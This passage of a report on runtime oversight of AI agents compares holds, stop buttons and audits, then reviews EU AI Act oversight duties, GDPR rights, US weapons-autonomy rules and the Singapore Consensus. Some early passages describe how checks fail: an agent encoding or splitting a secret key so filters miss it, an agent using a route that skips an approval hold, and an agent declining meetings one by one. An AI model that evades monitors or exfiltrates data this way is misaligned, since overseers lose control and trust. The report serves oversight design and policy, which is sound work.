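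Suppose the message contains the characters "k7Q2". They are harmless if they came from an order number, but not if they are part of the key. A check that sees only the message receives the same text either way, so it has to give the same answer. Chen and colleagues state this generally. Let H and H′ be two histories of everything an agent did, and let π(H) be the part of H that a check can see. If

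π(H) = π(H′)

but only H is harmful, the check cannot reliably tell whether to allow the action. A filter that knows the key can look for an exact copy, but may miss one that the agent has encoded or split up. Cordon instead follows the path from the log to the summary and from the summary to the message.

In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) likewise argues for checks that track earlier steps, which are needed to enforce Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file. Tallam also wants these checks to be able to defer an action until some condition holds, whereas current systems often only allow or deny it.

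These paths are hard to follow because a language model may draw on anything it has read. The software will block too much if it treats every message as derived from every file, but it will miss leaks if it counts only obvious copying. The wider view also covers only one task at a time. In Baum and colleagues' example, the research leader's agent declined meetings one by one, so a check on each task would have allowed every refusal that hurt the students.

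### Objections to waiting

Agents often need the result of one step before they can take the next. Mohammadi and colleagues handle this by returning a placeholder, so an agent can queue an email and carry on with other work. Cordon lets the agent read its own draft as if the changes were real. Neither method can supply a fact that only an outsider knows. If the agent has to ask a supplier for a price, someone must release that email before the agent can write the rest of the order, so nobody can judge the finished task as a whole. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend grouping only the actions that must take effect together, which is usually one phase of the work.

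Urgent work, such as securing a public server that is exposing patients' records, cannot wait two days. The company can often split the job by taking the server offline now, a reversible step, and leaving permanent deletion for later. Abdelwahab gives Railway's version of this rule as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". But a payment due at five o'clock has no reversible part, so the company must either have someone available to approve it or accept the risk of letting it through without approval.

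People outside the system may act on a change that is still provisional. In the travel example, the hotel sees the booking at once and may turn away another guest before the agent cancels. Atomix makes its other agents wait until a change is settled, but it cannot control the hotel. Mohammadi and colleagues accept this limitation so that Atomix can work with unmodified services. A designer can reduce the problem by keeping more of the work in a draft area, where outsiders cannot see it.

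A longer delay gives the manager more time to refuse, but it also gives the draft more time to become outdated. If a colleague changes a price after the agent has used it in a quotation, the manager may approve the wrong figure. When another job changes data that a waiting job relied on, Atomix cancels the waiting job and tries it again, but it cannot detect changes made outside Atomix.

Even after approval, the software has to release the effects one at a time. If a payment goes out and the letter explaining it then fails to send, nobody can simply recall the payment. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that Atomix cannot prevent such partial releases unless the outside services cooperate. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and reports what went out and what did not.

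An agent may also find a route that skips the hold, as happened at Railway before it added the delay to its API. Cordon either blocks tools that cannot describe their effects or records them as violations, but a record made after the effect allows only an audit.

Finally, the software has to identify which actions to hold. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately mislabeled irreversible messages, Atomix released 300 of the 500 invalid ones. Such mistakes are likely in practice, since Waghmare and Sufi disagreed with many of their own draft labels when they reviewed them. A cautious designer would hold any action whose label is in doubt, even though this would delay some harmless work unnecessarily.

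## What do laws and official guidance require?

Laws and official guidance often call for human oversight of AI, but few specify whether a person must be able to refuse an action, stop it or review it afterwards. What they require usually depends on a few key words, some of which are not yet binding.

### Four duties in the EU AI Act

The oversight duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems. These are safety components of certain regulated products, or systems for use in eight listed areas, including recruitment, education and the courts. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has fewer.

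The oversight rules are in the European Commission's *Article 14* (official text as of 27 July 2026), and the logging rules are in its *Article 12*.

| Provision | Operative words | What people get |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14(5), for certain biometric identifications | "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" | A veto |
| Article 14(4)(d) | "disregard, override or reverse the output" | A veto or a remedy, depending on when they can act |
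| Article 14(4)(e) | "come to a halt in a safe state" | Interruption |
| Article 12(1) | "automatic recording of events (logs)" | Records for an audit |

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act creates the clearest veto. It covers remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, so it may not act if they don't respond. But the system has already scanned everyone's face by then, so the veto covers only what the deployer does next.

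A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms 40 percent of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 16 percent. If the same blurred photographs mislead them, both could confirm as many as 40 percent. In the face-matching experiment described earlier, most participants failed to overturn the system's errors, so a second person who sees the same suggestion may well fail too.

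*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) calls this duty absolute, but the law exempts police, migration, border and asylum authorities from using two people where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. The exemption covers uses in which a false match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

The power in Article 14(4) to "disregard, override or reverse" an output depends on timing. A recruiter who sees a low score for an applicant can disregard it before it has any effect, which amounts to a veto. If an agent sends the rejection itself, the recruiter can only try to reverse it. Article 14(4) does not require a person to review an output before it takes effect, and its powers apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) object that the provision assumes people can follow an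 agent's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is feasible.

Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, the logs must also show who verified each match, so an investigator can audit the veto. But the article does not require the logs to be inaccessible to the agent, and it provides no remedy. Under other articles, providers must report serious incidents and investigate them. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that nothing specifically requires the provider of a high-risk system to report the investigation's findings.

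None of the four duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* shows the new dates, with the logging duties unchanged.

Systems already on the market by those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using a recruitment agent that reached the market in November 2027 without these duties ever applying, as long as its design does not change significantly.

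### A stop button that comes too late

Suppose a recruitment agent emails an applicant a rejection within a second of deciding on it. The employer's screen has a stop button that ends the agent's process immediately and leaves no half-finished work, so the system can "come to a halt in a safe state", as Article 14(4)(e) requires. But the manager needs 20 seconds to notice a mistake and react, and by then the applicant has received the email.

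The provision describes the system's condition after the stop but sets no limit on the harm that may occur first. A stop button can therefore satisfy the wording even if the manager always responds after an action has taken effect. The button could still cut short a long run of mistaken rejections.

A provider that offered only an ineffective stop button might still violate Article 14 as a whole, because the article requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system and that oversight measures match its risks and autonomy. But it does not say how quickly a stop must work to be effective. Technical standards are supposed to define such general terms more precisely, and the European standards bodies were aiming to finish them in late 2026.

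An employer might save time by switching off a well-designed control, even one the provider recommends, such as having a person approve every rejection. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act does not clearly forbid this. Deployers must assign competent people to oversight, monitor the system and suspend it when certain risks arise. They must also follow the provider's instructions. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this duty obliges deployers to set up complex oversight mechanisms, though a court could read it more strictly.

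A manager who can only intervene late may also get the blame. Nannini and colleagues cite a legal analysis by Fink, which warns that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge" for failures they could not realistically prevent. This is Olson's responsibility-authority double bind, but here the law would help create it.

### Is review afterwards enough for an irreversible action?

Nannini and colleagues argue that review afterwards can be legally insufficient when an agent takes irreversible actions, such as emailing outsiders, making payments or changing live databases. They reason that Article 14 requires oversight to match the risk, and that a review cannot reduce the risk from an action that has already done permanent harm.

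They conclude that review alone is insufficient only if the provider's risk assessment finds that being unable to undo an action leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They say explicitly that the Act does not require approval before every action. An agent could email applicants their interview times with only a later audit, even though nobody can unsend the email. But if the agent might reject applicants because of a disability, the same reasoning could require a person to step in before the rejection goes out.

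This interpretation is not settled law. It rests on the general wording of Article 14 rather than on a court ruling, and Nannini and colleagues note that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026. It also leaves much to the provider, which usually assesses its own system. The Act requires an outside assessment only in limited circumstances.

When review is not enough, Nannini and colleagues call for "real-time" measures, such as confirmation prompts, limits the deployer can adjust and, where feasible, an undo function. For an action that is both fast and irreversible, only a prompt or limit that blocks it beforehand would meet their test.

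Under one proposal, software would reduce delays by tracking which of an agent's planned steps depend on the one awaiting approval and letting the others continue. For example, the agent could keep arranging interviews for other posts while a manager considers a job offer. Once the manager decides, the software would check the dependent steps against current information before running them, which reduces the risk of acting on an outdated draft.

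Nannini and colleagues also interpret the Act's cybersecurity duties as requiring some barriers outside the model. For example, an agent that summarises email should have permission to read messages but not to send or delete them. If regulators adopt this interpretation, the law would require some standing prohibitions.

None of this would necessarily have helped PocketOS, because a coding agent is not ordinarily a high-risk system, and losing a company's data is mostly commercial harm, not harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Nannini and colleagues identify a wider gap in EU law. If an agent is neither high-risk nor part of a physical product, cybersecurity rules may apply to it, but no law requires its provider to ensure in advance that its normal operation does not harm people.

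### A right for the person affected

Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives oversight powers to people working for the deployer, while the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives rights to the person a decision concerns. Article 22 of the GDPR, as adopted in 2016, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are made entirely by machine and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as an automatic refusal of credit.

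An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

People typically use these rights after the decision. Suppose a bank's agent refuses a mortgage on Monday, the applicant objects, and an employee approves it on Friday. By then, the seller may have accepted another buyer's offer. The right to contest lets the affected person start a review that may lead to a remedy, but it does not stop the refusal from taking effect in the meantime.

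This right can still expose errors that a stop button would not, because the applicant may know that the bank used the wrong salary when nobody at the bank has any reason to check. The AI Act contains a related right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in certain significant decisions, which could help people decide what to contest. According to Nannini and colleagues, Spain's data protection authority confirmed in February 2026 that an agent's autonomy does not remove the legal responsibility of the organisation that deploys it, which here is the bank.

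### Stopping a weapon in time

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapons, includes a deadline for intervention that the EU's stop-button provision lacks. It defines an "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system" as one whose operators must be able to intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon malfunctions.

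A button that always works too late would not meet this definition, because the response-time condition requires that operators be able to finish responding before the damage becomes unacceptable. The definition still allows some damage, and it sets no threshold for how much is unacceptable.

It also applies to only one category of weapon. The directive does not require a person to approve every attack, though War on the Rocks points out that officials and commentators often cite it as if it did. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and requires senior officials to give many autonomous weapons an extra review before development and again before use.

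Some operator-supervised weapons are exempt from that review, including systems that defend crewed ships or bases against objects such as incoming missiles when an attack is very fast or involves many targets at once. The exemption is practical because a crew that waited to approve each shot might be killed. But it relies on supervision when operators have the least time to notice and stop a mistake.

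For weapons that do need the review, officials must verify that the weapon is designed to complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intends. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator before continuing. This safeguard works even if the operator has not noticed a problem. The department can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The definition dates from January 2023, and a newer version may change it. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 told the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives a 90-day deadline, which passed in early September. US senator Gallego (2026) raised concerns about a rapid update in a letter to the defence secretary, and asked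 how the department would manage the risks if it shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgement.

### Guidance without legal force

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, addresses the choice of guarantee more directly than any of these laws. It matches oversight to an action's risk and reversibility. The options in its companion report on agents include approving actions beforehand, monitoring them live and reviewing them in batches.

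It also calls for operators to be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions through controls that the agent cannot tamper with. Whoever controls the environment where the agent runs is responsible for halting the agent and, when necessary, reversing its effects. In the PocketOS case, that could have included Railway, which held the only recent backups.

The Singapore Consensus is a research consensus with no legal force, and its contributors state that it is not a policy document. Singapore's government has separate, voluntary guidance for organisations that use agents. It recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, including for irreversible actions, high-stakes decisions and unusual behaviour.

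### Who should choose the guarantee?

The argument for leaving the choice to deployers is that they know what an action does in their own setting. An employer that keeps every application open for a month could rely on an audit, because a manager can correct a mistaken rejection the next day. Another employer using the same agent may fill the post that evening, so it needs a veto. A law that required approval for every rejection would impose a safeguard on the first employer that it hardly needs.

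Approval also takes time, and Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge that oversight can undermine the autonomy that makes an agent worth using. Flexible wording may also last longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before agents based on language models were in common use, and a detailed list of required controls written then would probably be out of date by now.

The case for prescribing the guarantee by law is that the deployer who would otherwise choose it often does not suffer the harm. If an employer skips approval to save money, the applicant is the one who loses the job. Shavell's analysis suggests that the threat of damages will not correct this if applicants rarely sue or the employer could not pay.

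Flexible rules are also harder to enforce. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that such rules invite companies to interpret the same duty differently. In a 2023 study they cite, experts could not clearly place nearly 40 percent of 106 AI uses in the Act's risk categories. The study predates the final Act, but it suggests that companies may disagree even about whether the oversight duties apply to them.

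Requiring a specific mechanism by law works best when lawmakers know the regulated action well. The US market-access rule can require pre-trade limits because software can check every order's size and price. An agent's next action might be almost anything, so a rule that required the same mechanism for every action would often require the wrong one.

A law could instead prescribe the result and let deployers choose how to achieve it. For actions that could do serious and irreversible harm to outsiders, a deployer would have to show that people can refuse or stop the action before the harm occurs. An employer might require someone to approve each rejection of a job applicant on screen, or hold every rejection for a day and alert a manager. A regulator could test either arrangement with dummy applications and time people's responses.

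This approach would rule out a stop button that always comes too late, without requiring approval for harmless work. But someone would still have to decide which actions are irreversible, and Waghmare and Sufi's review of their own labels shows how much careful people can disagree on this.
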